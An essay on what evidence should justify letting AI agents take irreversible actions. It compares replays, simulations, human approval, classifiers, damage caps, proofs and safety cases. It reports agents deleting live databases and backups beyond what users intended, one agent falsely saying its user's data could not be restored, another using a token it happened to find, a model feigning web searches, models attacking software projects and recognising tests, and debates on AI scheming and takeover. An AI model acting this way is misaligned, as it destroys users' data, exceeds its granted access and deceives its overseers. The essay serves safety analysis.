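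The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2. A manager with a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have approved the model based on the forecast, although its real rate was more than three times the limit.

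Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to differences between the replay software and the live system. They calculate that without these differences, their largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5, so the requests themselves were realistic enough. The researchers have since fixed what they think was the main fault. Agents that use tools will be harder to replay, because the result of each step depends on files and services that may have since changed.

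To deal with this, the researchers had a language model imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. They gave it the original record, a copy of the code from the time, a database of earlier tool answers and read-only access to network services. Another model tried to pick the real run from pairs of real and simulated ones. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these aids and 49.5% when it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is impressive, but the judge was also a language model, and fooling a judge doesn't show that the agent fails as often in simulation as in real use. Replaying GPT-5.4's own tasks with GPT-5.4 gave better evidence, because the rates of misbehaviour were similar to the real ones.

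### Ordinary use and extreme situations

Tests of ordinary work and of extreme situations can rank the same models in opposite orders. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported more attacks from Astra than from Sol. Both results may well be correct, because most coding tasks don't leave an agent with an attack on a stranger as the only apparent way forward. OpenAI's result matters more for choosing a coding assistant, but AISI's probably matters more for deciding whether to take an irreversible action.

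Replays are also likely to miss rare disasters. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. OpenAI recommends traditional tests for risks that are rare but severe. A first action, such as the hospital's deletion, has no records to replay.

The remaining evidence comes from purpose-built tests, which models recognise most easily. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's findings, gives failure rates on Anthropic's test for destructive actions on live systems: 25% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The improvement is large, and probably not all due to test recognition. But Mythos 5, a later model in the same line, attacked a real software project, so a good score on one kind of harm is weak evidence about another.

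The hospital's best option is to rehearse on a full, well-guarded copy of its own systems, including the real records. The agent would have far fewer clues that it was in a test, and the engineers could restore the copy after each deletion. They should cut every connection from the copy to the outside world, because the July incident began in a test that still had one. But the missing connections would also be a clue, so the copy would need imitations of the pharmacy and laboratory good enough to keep the agent from noticing.

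## What checks now stand before an AI agent's irreversible action?

However well the rehearsal on a full copy goes, the hospital's agent will eventually send a deletion command to the real database. Several checks can still stop that command or limit its harm. People who use coding agents already rely on these checks, so there is some evidence about how well they work.

### How often do agents do something irreversible?

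Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending a message) by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's Claude models. Claude classified each call based on the agent's instructions and the conversation so far. About 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as emailing a customer. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of all calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

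The 0.8% is about 8,000 calls. It is a share of individual actions, and an agent may take hundreds in one job. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, a job of 100 calls would have about a 55% chance of including at least one.

The figure for human involvement is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes identified a person as involved when nobody was. It also fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for complex ones, and a hospital migration is complex. The published figures don't show how often a person was involved in irreversible calls. In principle, every irreversible call could be among the 27% of all calls that had nobody involved.

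The study has other limitations, most of which Anthropic acknowledges. The researchers could not read the conversations for privacy reasons, and they could not link separate calls into a whole job. Claude could not see a backup or a later human review unless the conversation mentioned it, so it may have misjudged how reversible some actions were. Some calls were probably tests with no real consequences. Nearly half the sample was software engineering, where mistakes are often easier to undo than in a hospital.

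### What each check can do

Some checks make a mistake less likely, and others make it less harmful:

| Check | Main effect | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves the action | Fewer mistakes | The person doesn't read the request |
| A classifier, a second AI model, screens the action | Fewer mistakes | It misjudges what the user wanted |
| A dry run lists what the command would change | Fewer mistakes | The list is wrong, or nobody reads it |
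| Limited permissions | Fewer mistakes, and less damage from each | Someone gives the agent more access than it needs |
| Delayed execution | Less damage | Nobody notices the mistake in time |
| Backups and undo | Less damage | The backup is missing, broken or within the agent's reach |

Limited permissions appear in both columns because an agent that can't reach the live database can't delete it, and an agent with access to only one ward's records can lose only those. These limits include sandboxes, which confine an agent to one part of a computer, and access tokens that work for only one project.

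Users often switch these protections off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, started in a mode that skips permission checks. OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux said this happened most often when users had given the model full access without a sandbox or automatic review. The model would try to change the setting that identifies the user's home folder so that it pointed to a temporary folder, then delete the real home folder by mistake.

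### Do people read what they approve?

Claude Code used to ask for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. By August 2026, according to Anthropic, users were approving 97% of these requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because most of the commands were probably harmless and a careful user would have approved them too. But users rejected 39% of Claude's plans. They may review a plan more carefully than one command in a long series, but they also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

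Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment. Once in each session, a permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, and the testers caught six of those it allowed. Requiring both the classifier and a person to approve would therefore have stopped 943 commands, hardly more than the classifier alone.

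The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. The hospital's managers would probably read a request to delete their own database more carefully. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its agent can work with fewer interruptions. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and even testers who had seen few requests let through about five out of six. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026), an Amazon engineer says that people rely on AI so much that they stop reviewing its code.

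Asking a clinician to approve 200,000 converted records one at a time would be a poor check, because a signature on the last record would be little evidence that it was converted correctly.

### Can a classifier do the checking instead?

In August 2026 Anthropic made classifier review, which it calls auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its non-enterprise plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the original design. Harmless actions, such as reading a file, run without review. A fast filter checks riskier actions, and the classifier reasons more carefully about any that the filter doesn't pass. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision.

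If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

In an early test, the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history.

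Later results were better. The safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with artificial examples, and after Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on those examples fell from 12% to 7%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

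The classifier's main limitation for the hospital is that it mostly checks whether the user authorised an action, and the managers have authorised the deletion. If the agent has cut the end off 3,000 allergy notes and reports that the migration succeeded, the deletion is still what they asked for. The classifier can't find the damaged notes because it doesn't see what the agent's tools return. Although it is a good check against an agent that deletes something on its own initiative, it offers little protection when a user orders a deletion because of a false belief. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

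### Which checks failed when agents deleted live data?

In the Replit case of July 2025, the user, Jason Lemkin, had instructed the agent to freeze changes, but the software did not enforce the freeze. Replit's chief executive said an agent working in development should never have been able to delete live data. According to Fortune, the company responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones and building a mode in which the agent can only plan.

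The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he later tried the rollback himself and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. An undo therefore existed, and the missing check was a limit on the agent's permissions.

A case from February 2026 shows how a dry run can fail. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev describes using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud. The agent advised him to keep the site separate from the setup that already ran his online course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

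He managed both with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems. Terraform records what already exists in a state file. Its dry run compares that file with the design the user wants and lists the changes the real command would make. Grigorev had left the state file on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing systems and listed everything to be created again. He had let the agent do the dry run and then run the real command, and he noticed the strangely long list only after Terraform had started creating duplicates.

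He then told the agent to delete the duplicates and gave it an archive from the old computer. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the live course platform. It then proposed using Terraform to destroy everything listed in the file, which sounded reasonable to Grigorev, so he didn't stop it. Terraform deleted the platform, including two and a half years of students' work, along with the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it a day later.

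A dry run is a small simulation, and the state file is its model of the world. In this case the model was wrong twice. It first left out systems that existed, and then it included live systems that Grigorev thought he was leaving alone. A dry run with the second file would have listed the live database among the things to destroy, so a person who read the list could have prevented the loss.

alexeyondata also lists the safeguards he has added since. He reviews every plan and runs the commands himself, and he keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, an automated job restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a simple query on it. The hospital could usefully copy this, though a query that only counts rows wouldn't reveal a truncated allergy note.

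Several checks failed in the PocketOS case of April 2026. The token that the agent found gave access to the whole Railway account, although Railway also offered tokens for a single project. Abdelwahab admits in Railway's own write-up, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work needed. The agent's command also made the backups appear to be gone, which helps explain why recovery seemed impossible at first, but Railway had kept separate disaster backups offsite.

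Railway also knew that its programming interface lacked the dashboard's 48-hour delay. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, an employee explained this to another customer, who had lost data the same way on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. Railway would have done better to add the delay then, since the fix took only days.

Where a backup is kept seems to matter as much as whether it exists. In November 2026, Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that he recovered them from Dropbox's version history, which the agent couldn't reach. In October, a Swedish television production's backup failed after an agent reportedly deleted a finished season. The raw footage survived, but the editors had to cut the season again, according to Tom's Hardware.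 The broadcaster blamed "the human factor" rather than AI.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which does not apply yet, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to stop the system and override its output, and the design must help them stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action.

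An amending law published in July 2026 postponed this duty and most others for high-risk systems (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The original date was 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Garrigues, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products.

The high-risk list includes uses in critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. An agent that moves medical records is probably not covered unless it counts as part of a medical device. The Act classifies systems by their use, not by whether their actions are reversible, so an agent that screens job applications faces stricter rules than one that deletes a hospital's database.

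Article 60 covers tests of high-risk systems in real conditions before they go on sale. The developer needs an authority's approval and, in most cases, participants' informed consent. People must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. This is a sensible protection, but it means that nobody can use such a test to try out an irreversible action. The evidence for that action has to come from elsewhere, most likely a simulation.

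The Act barely addresses the quality of such a simulation. Developers must test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and the test data must be representative of the setting where the system will work. Developers could meet the data rule by using representative patients in an inaccurate simulation. The EU requires a much more thorough assessment of the simulators used to test driverless cars.

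### Company rules and American bills

Anthropic opposes laws that would make people approve every action. It argues in its study of agents that such rules would slow work without necessarily making it safer, and that people most need to be able to monitor an agent and intervene. The results with the testers support the first claim. But monitoring helps only if there is time to intervene, and a deletion can finish in seconds.

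Requiring human approval only for irreversible actions would avoid much of the slowdown. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible, a person would review about eight in every thousand. That should reduce fatigue, although the testers did badly even when fresh. The rule would depend on software recognising which actions are irreversible, and Grigorev's agent treated its action as a cleanup of duplicates.

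In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models that ranks human control above finishing a task, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The PocketOS agent used a token it happened to find, which an agent following this code probably would not have done. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a code doesn't show that a model follows it. Tests may not show this either, because a model that recognises them could follow the code only while being tested.

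Three proposals in the US Congress, none of them law yet, would set up evaluations of the most advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Liability would give developers a reason to care whether their tests predict real behaviour. The new regulator would probably decide how realistic an official evaluation must be.

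The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring that simulators be validated. Developers of the most advanced models who sign it agree that their evaluations should have "external validity", meaning that the results should be a reasonable guide to what the model does outside the test. Simulated environments should be judged by the same standard, but the commitment concerns large-scale risks from the model itself and doesn't cover a customer who builds a simulation to test an agent on one job.

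No AI rule now in force seems to require the hospital to compare its mock-up with the real systems before relying on the results. Laws on data protection and medical records would still apply to the deletion, but they were not written for evaluating simulators.

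## What standard of evidence would suit AI agents?

If the law doesn't make the hospital compare its mock-up with the real systems, its managers need some other standard for deciding whether the agent may act. The rules for cars, simulators and rocket launches suggest four, and AI researchers have proposed a fifth:

- Real tests: simulation never suffices alone, so part of the evidence must come from real operation.
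- Sliding scale: validation must be better when more is at stake and when more of the decision rests on simulation.
- Track record: the estimated chance of failure starts from how often similar first actions have failed.
- Damage cap: the agent may act if even a complete failure would do no more than a set amount of harm.
- Proof: the agent may act if someone has proved the action safe according to an explicit model of the world.

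We can try these standards on three actions: a shop's agent sends a customer a £40 refund, the hospital's agent deletes the old database, and a power company's agent switches equipment on the grid so that a crew can repair a line. The shop may never get its £40 back, but it can't lose more than that. A switching error could black out a town or electrocute a crew member.

### Real tests and the sliding scale

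The EU already forbids approving driverless cars on simulation alone. Nobody seems to have proposed the same rule for AI agents in general, so applying it to them is an extrapolation. The rule's weakness is that a first irreversible action has no real precedent. A strict reading would forbid the deletion forever, while a loose one would let the hospital comply by having the agent convert a single real record. A better version would require a real test of every reversible step and a separate argument for each of the others. NASA did roughly this for Curiosity when it tested the parachute, radar and engines separately.

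Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, give a reason not to rely too heavily on tests of any kind. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because the planes didn't crash during testing. The same must be true of an agent, and a few supervised refunds won't show how carefully its developer trained it.

The sliding scale comes from NASA, and the FDA has proposed one with the same two factors for AI models that support decisions about drugs. The FDA says its staff already review applications in a similar way. But these models give evidence to people, who then decide, so applying the scale to agents that act is again an inference. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) deals with agents directly and proposes that a company register each action as reversible, compensable or irreversible. A doubt that leads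 only to monitoring when an action is reversible could then send an irreversible action to a person.

With a sliding scale, the hospital knows it must work harder but not when it has done enough. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that the public and regulators, instead of companies, set an acceptable failure rate for each high-risk kind of AI. No major jurisdiction has done this. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes stopping tests once the chance of meeting a previously unseen kind of failure is small enough. That could suit refunds, because one day's requests look much like the next day's. But the method assumes that real use follows a fixed pattern, and a one-time deletion has no pattern to sample.

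### The track record

The FAA makes rocket companies start from the record of similar vehicles. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) suggests that people assessing AI can similarly use archives of past harmful events to estimate probabilities, and that they should tell decision-makers whether the knowledge behind an estimate is strong, moderate or weak. The paper is about fairness, so extending its advice to irreversible actions is an inference, though a fairly small one.

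AI agents have hardly any usable record. Incident archives record failures but not successes, and last year's agents may have been very different from this year's. The record would also have to be long. In the earlier example with invented gains and losses, the hospital should accept at most a 0.5% chance of failure. By the rule of three, supporting that figure would take about 600 similar first deletions without a failure.

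Even a short record of similar first actions is useful because it keeps a company from assuming that its own risk is close to zero. If 20 such actions all went well, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%, so a manager would have to base the decision on something other than the record.

### Capping the damage

A cap limits losses even if nobody knows how often the agent fails. With a limit of £100 per refund and £5,000 a day, a completely broken agent can cost the shop at most £5,000 before someone reviews the day's payments. Launch licensing relies on the same idea, as do some proposed controls for AI agents. Under the scheme in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an agent at the second-highest of five levels can take consequential actions alone, but only within set limits on its authority.

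*The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes an "irreversibility budget" for military agents. Each action has a score from 0 (something like reading a database) to 1 (sending an authorisation to release a weapon). The agent keeps a running total of these scores, and when the total reaches the budget, the agent must stop until a person authorises it to continue.

Adding up scores for such different harms is questionable, because a hundred minor actions at 0.01 each would count as much as one weapons release. Separate limits for money, records and people would be better.

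A cap also depends on someone's estimate of the worst that could happen, which may itself come from a simulation. A blackout can spread far from the switch that started it, so a limit on how many homes could lose power is only as reliable as the grid model. Physical limits are best, such as a lock on the switch that feeds the line under repair, which protects the crew even if the model is wrong.

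### Proving that an action is safe

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that tests alone can't justify trusting AI where a failure would be very serious. It says developers of such systems should supply a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification according to the model, or at least puts an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

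Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5 by how much trust they deserve. A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect is only at level 1, which would presumably include the video models that robot researchers use. At level 3, human experts have audited the whole model. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Yu (2026), concludes that accurate predictions are not enough to show that a world model is safe to rely on, since errors in observation, memory or feedback can still lead to an unsafe decision.

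*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of translating a program into another language and proving that both versions do the same thing. The hospital could ask for a similar proof that its conversion loses nothing, meaning that engineers could rebuild every old record from the new one.

Even a correct proof is only as good as the model. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a plan of n steps that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least:

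(1 − ε)^n

If the model has a 0.1% chance of error at each step, the guarantee for a 100-step job is only about 90%. Keeping the risk below 0.5% would require a model that is wrong no more than about once in 20,000 steps. Establishing that error rate would again require validating the model against the real world.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* points out that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover, but it showed only that the program was free of certain internal faults and proved nothing about the parachute. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that the approach only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. The specification can also be wrong, since "no patient comes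 to harm" is harder to write in mathematics than "no field has changed".

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the 2024 paper, answers these objections by arguing that a model can be imprecise as long as it is correct. For example, a proof can use a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, provided that prediction is true. This is a good reply for the power grid, where engineers can limit the current in a line without predicting each household's electricity use.

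The same reply also relies on monitors, which would hand control to a simpler, safer system if events stopped matching the model. Monitors help much less when an action is irreversible. In one design the reply describes, the advanced system may act only while the simpler one could still recover. No simpler system can recover a database after someone has deleted the only copy, so the proof would have to cover the deletion itself.

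Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on such proofs through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) that it had cancelled a phase of the programme because general AI models were improving faster than expected. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis as of May 2026, that £18 million went to verification tools instead and that timely international agreement on requiring proofs had become less likely. The programme's intended uses include balancing the power grid, but it is starting with cybersecurity.

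Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs. That seems right, because making proofs easier to find doesn't correct a wrong model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with guarantees as a research priority but calls them challenging to build. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents refine a checkable model as they act. That could help with an action the agent has already taken many times, such as operating a switch on a grid, but not with a deletion that happens only once.

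### Where the standards disagree

Each standard would require different evidence for the three actions:

| Standard | £40 refund | Deleting the old database | Switching on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tests | A batch of real refunds that staff check | Supervised conversion of real records, and a real restoration from the offline copy | Supervised switching where no customer would lose power |
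| Sliding scale | A basic check of the mock payment system | A mock-up that matches a rehearsal on full copies of the hospital's systems | A grid model that matches measurements from that grid |
| Track record | The error rate of earlier automated refunds | The failure rate of similar deletions, with an allowance for using an agent | The failure rate of similar switching, with the same allowance |
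| Damage cap | Limits per refund and per day | A tested copy that the agent can't reach | An isolated section of grid, and locks that protect crews |
| Proof | No refund can exceed the price paid | The deletion can't start until the copy matches | No line will overload, according to the grid model |

Whether a careful operator could meet them today is a matter of judgement, but these answers seem reasonable:

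| Standard | Refund | Deletion | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tests | Yes | Not for the deletion itself | Yes |
| Sliding scale | Yes | Possibly, since it has no minimum | Yes, for predicting power flows |
| Track record | Probably | No | Probably not |
| Damage cap | Yes | Yes, for the data | Only in an isolated section |
| Proof | Yes, but it may not be worth the cost | Partly | Partly |

The standards agree about the refund, and the shop could sensibly rely on the cap alone. For the deletion, the track record is too short to justify anything, but the damage cap allows it as soon as a good copy exists. For the grid, a cap is hard to guarantee, but the simulation evidence is stronger because engineers understand electricity well and can check their model against continuous measurements.

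No standard is the strictest for every action, so writing just one into law would be a mistake. It is probably best to look first for a cap that holds even if the simulation is wrong. If there isn't one, the operator should have to meet all the other standards, because each covers a weakness in the others.

### Should the hospital's agent delete the database?

The agent should be allowed to transfer the real records in supervised stages, but a thousand runs without errors in the mock-up don't justify letting it delete the only copy of the original records.

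The runs alone don't show that the deletion is safe enough. They limit the failure rate in the mock-up to 0.3%, and the example allows 0.5%, which leaves 0.2 percentage points for cases that pass in the mock-up and fail in reality. Showing that such cases are that rare would take about 1,500 paired trials without a disagreement, and the hospital has only one old database to delete.

The managers should therefore make the deletion reversible rather than try to prove that it will go well. Once engineers have restored the whole offline copy and clinicians have read a sample that includes the oldest charts and the longest allergy notes, the deletion destroys only a duplicate, so the agent's failure rate matters much less.

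The standard of evidence shouldn't depend on the agent catching a mistake. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should. In one task, the agent was told to archive a single file and then delete everything in the folder. Gemini 3 Flash followed the instructions without pausing and deleted the archive it had just made.

Separate software should therefore run the check and refuse the deletion command until the copy matches the database. The check should run immediately before the deletion, because evidence can expire and an approval can cover an earlier version of an action (*From Intent to Execution Grant*, 2026). A person should then read the list of what the command will delete and give the order.

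None of this protects a patient whose allergy entry was lost when the records were converted, so most of the real tests should happen before staff start relying on the new records.

### Safety cases for AI

The hospital could set out this reasoning in a safety case, as car makers must under the new UN rules. AI developers have begun to write safety cases too. Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. To do that, a model would need to understand its own situation and be as stealthy as the most skilled humans. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini wasn't capable enough.

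*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people examined the safety case part-time for three months. They praised its clarity but found counterexamples to its claim about stealth. Software can also cause serious harm without stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes after installing faulty code. Both incidents involved only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary checks.

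These examples matter for any irreversible action because a single accepted change did the damage in each. CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight's loss was less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers used as a threshold for severe harm. They had to choose a threshold because DeepMind's case didn't define severe harm. They also couldn't tell if DeepMind had used the case to decide whether to release the model.

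A safety case can also become what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a document that exists to confirm a decision. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes to prevent this by testing the person who decides. That person has to explain the argument, predict how it would change if the evidence changed, list what they don't understand, and say whether the decision depends on it. TSB's directors had a 972-page memo, and making such a list might have helped them.

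Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary robot company that wanted an AI agent to write its code. They couldn't make a convincing case for the company's original plan, so they added controls and narrowed the decision to whether to pay for more controls and evidence. The hospital can likewise approve a rehearsal and leave the deletion for later. The method needs more testing, because Barrett and colleagues designed the tests of understanding but haven't yet given them to anyone.

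### An AI that could overpower its makers

All five standards assume that people will still be in charge after a failure. The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, concerns an AI so capable that this assumption would be false.

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, on the book's website, argues that developers can safely test an AI only before it is able to kill everyone, but that it must also be safe afterwards. It compares this to making a colleague called Bob the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would be a good dictator of the country. Bob knows that the townspeople can still remove him. Researchers could try to fool an AI into thinking it had real power, but an AI that falls for the trick is less capable than the one they are worried about. Any lesson from the weaker AI therefore depends on an untested theory of how its mind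 will change.

They don't think a long run of successes would solve this. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions but would fail for a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light. The only advance warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Crater's users also relied on it beyond the conditions in which it had been tested, but investigators could learn from the loss of *Columbia*.

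Yudkowsky and Soares would be persuaded by a theory of AI minds that could predict how an AI will think once it has real power. Nothing close to that exists, so they want everyone to stop building more powerful AI. The AI company Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world, calls predictions of doom like theirs unfalsifiable in an essay reposted as *Mechanize Work's Essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. The criticism is partly fair, because no test on a weaker AI would satisfy Yudkowsky and Soares by itself. But they do name the evidence they want, so their standard is demanding but not necessarily impossible to meet.

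Other people expect more chances to learn. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects the claim that it is more than 98% likely. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano compares training to breeding animals. He thinks that if the smartest of the friendly humans kept selecting for friendliness, the friendliness would plausibly last until far beyond present human abilities. In a discussion of *The Problem*, an essay that makes a case like the book's, one commenter estimated that three years of work with nearly human-level AI would make a takeover about a third as likely.

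For people who expect gradual change, the most useful evidence would presumably be a series of successful predictions. Before each release, a developer would forecast how often the new model will misbehave, then compare the forecast with its behavior in real use. OpenAI's replays of old conversations are an early version of this. A sudden jump in ability, or a badly wrong forecast, would be a reason to stop.

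Much depends on whether some AIs will have a real but poor chance of taking over. An AI with a 10% chance might try anyway, for fear that a later AI will replace it, and its failure would be a warning. We would get no such warning from an AI that waited until its chance was 95%. The UK AI Security Institute's incident in July 2026 is some evidence for both possibilities. Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and failed, and researchers learned a good deal from the attempt. But some newer models recognise the tests researchers built to study such attacks.

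Gradual progress can justify the next small step if a failure would be survivable, but it is much weaker evidence for a step after which nobody could correct a mistake. Such a step has no damage cap, no record of similar cases and no real test, so the only evidence left is a proof or a very well-tested theory. Dalrymple and colleagues are fairly hopeful about a proof, arguing that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably, it must be possible to model the world accurately. But it doesn't follow that people could check such a model, because the AI's understanding of the world may be unreadable to them. One can accept all this and still think that disaster is much less likely than Yudkowsky and Soares do.

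### Who should judge, and who should pay?

The developer knows the most about the agent but also has the most to gain from its approval. An outside assessor has less reason to be lenient but often lacks information. DeepMind's reviewers, for instance, had no description of the complete system they were assessing or of how staff would use it.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that a government agency, a nonprofit or another third party should certify how independently an agent may act. The developer would supply the evidence, and each certificate would cover a particular version of the agent in a particular setting. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) lists questions that an outsider should be able to answer about any consequential action, including how independent the checker is from the agent and whether the checker can stop the action. An assessor who can only write a report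 afterwards would be of little use to the hospital.

Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Neither the developer nor the assessor seems the right choice, because the public bears much of the risk. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave the decision to collective deliberation, and *Bounding the Black Box* proposes a similar approach.

The three actions don't all need the same judge. The shop can decide about its own refunds. At the hospital, an independent assessor should choose the difficult records and witness the test of the offline copy before the managers decide. A regulator should set the limits for the power company, because the households that would lose their electricity had no say in whether to use the agent. A company that builds an AI able to overpower people should not be the only judge of whether it is safe.

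*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) ties how independently an agent may act to how much accountability the organisation using it is willing to accept. This gives the organisation a reason to be careful, but it can accept accountability for harm that only others suffer. At PocketOS and TSB, much of the harm fell on customers.

It would be fairest for the hospital to compensate an injured patient first and then recover the money from whoever made the mistake. A patient can't be expected to find out whether the agent, the mock-up or the new database was at fault. Assessors should pay for careless work, since otherwise they would have little reason to refuse anything. They shouldn't pay for every bad outcome, because they would then refuse almost everything.

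A promise to pay is also worth less as the possible loss grows, because a company that blacks out a city may go bankrupt before it has compensated everyone. The power company should therefore have to show that it has enough insurance before its agent operates a switch.
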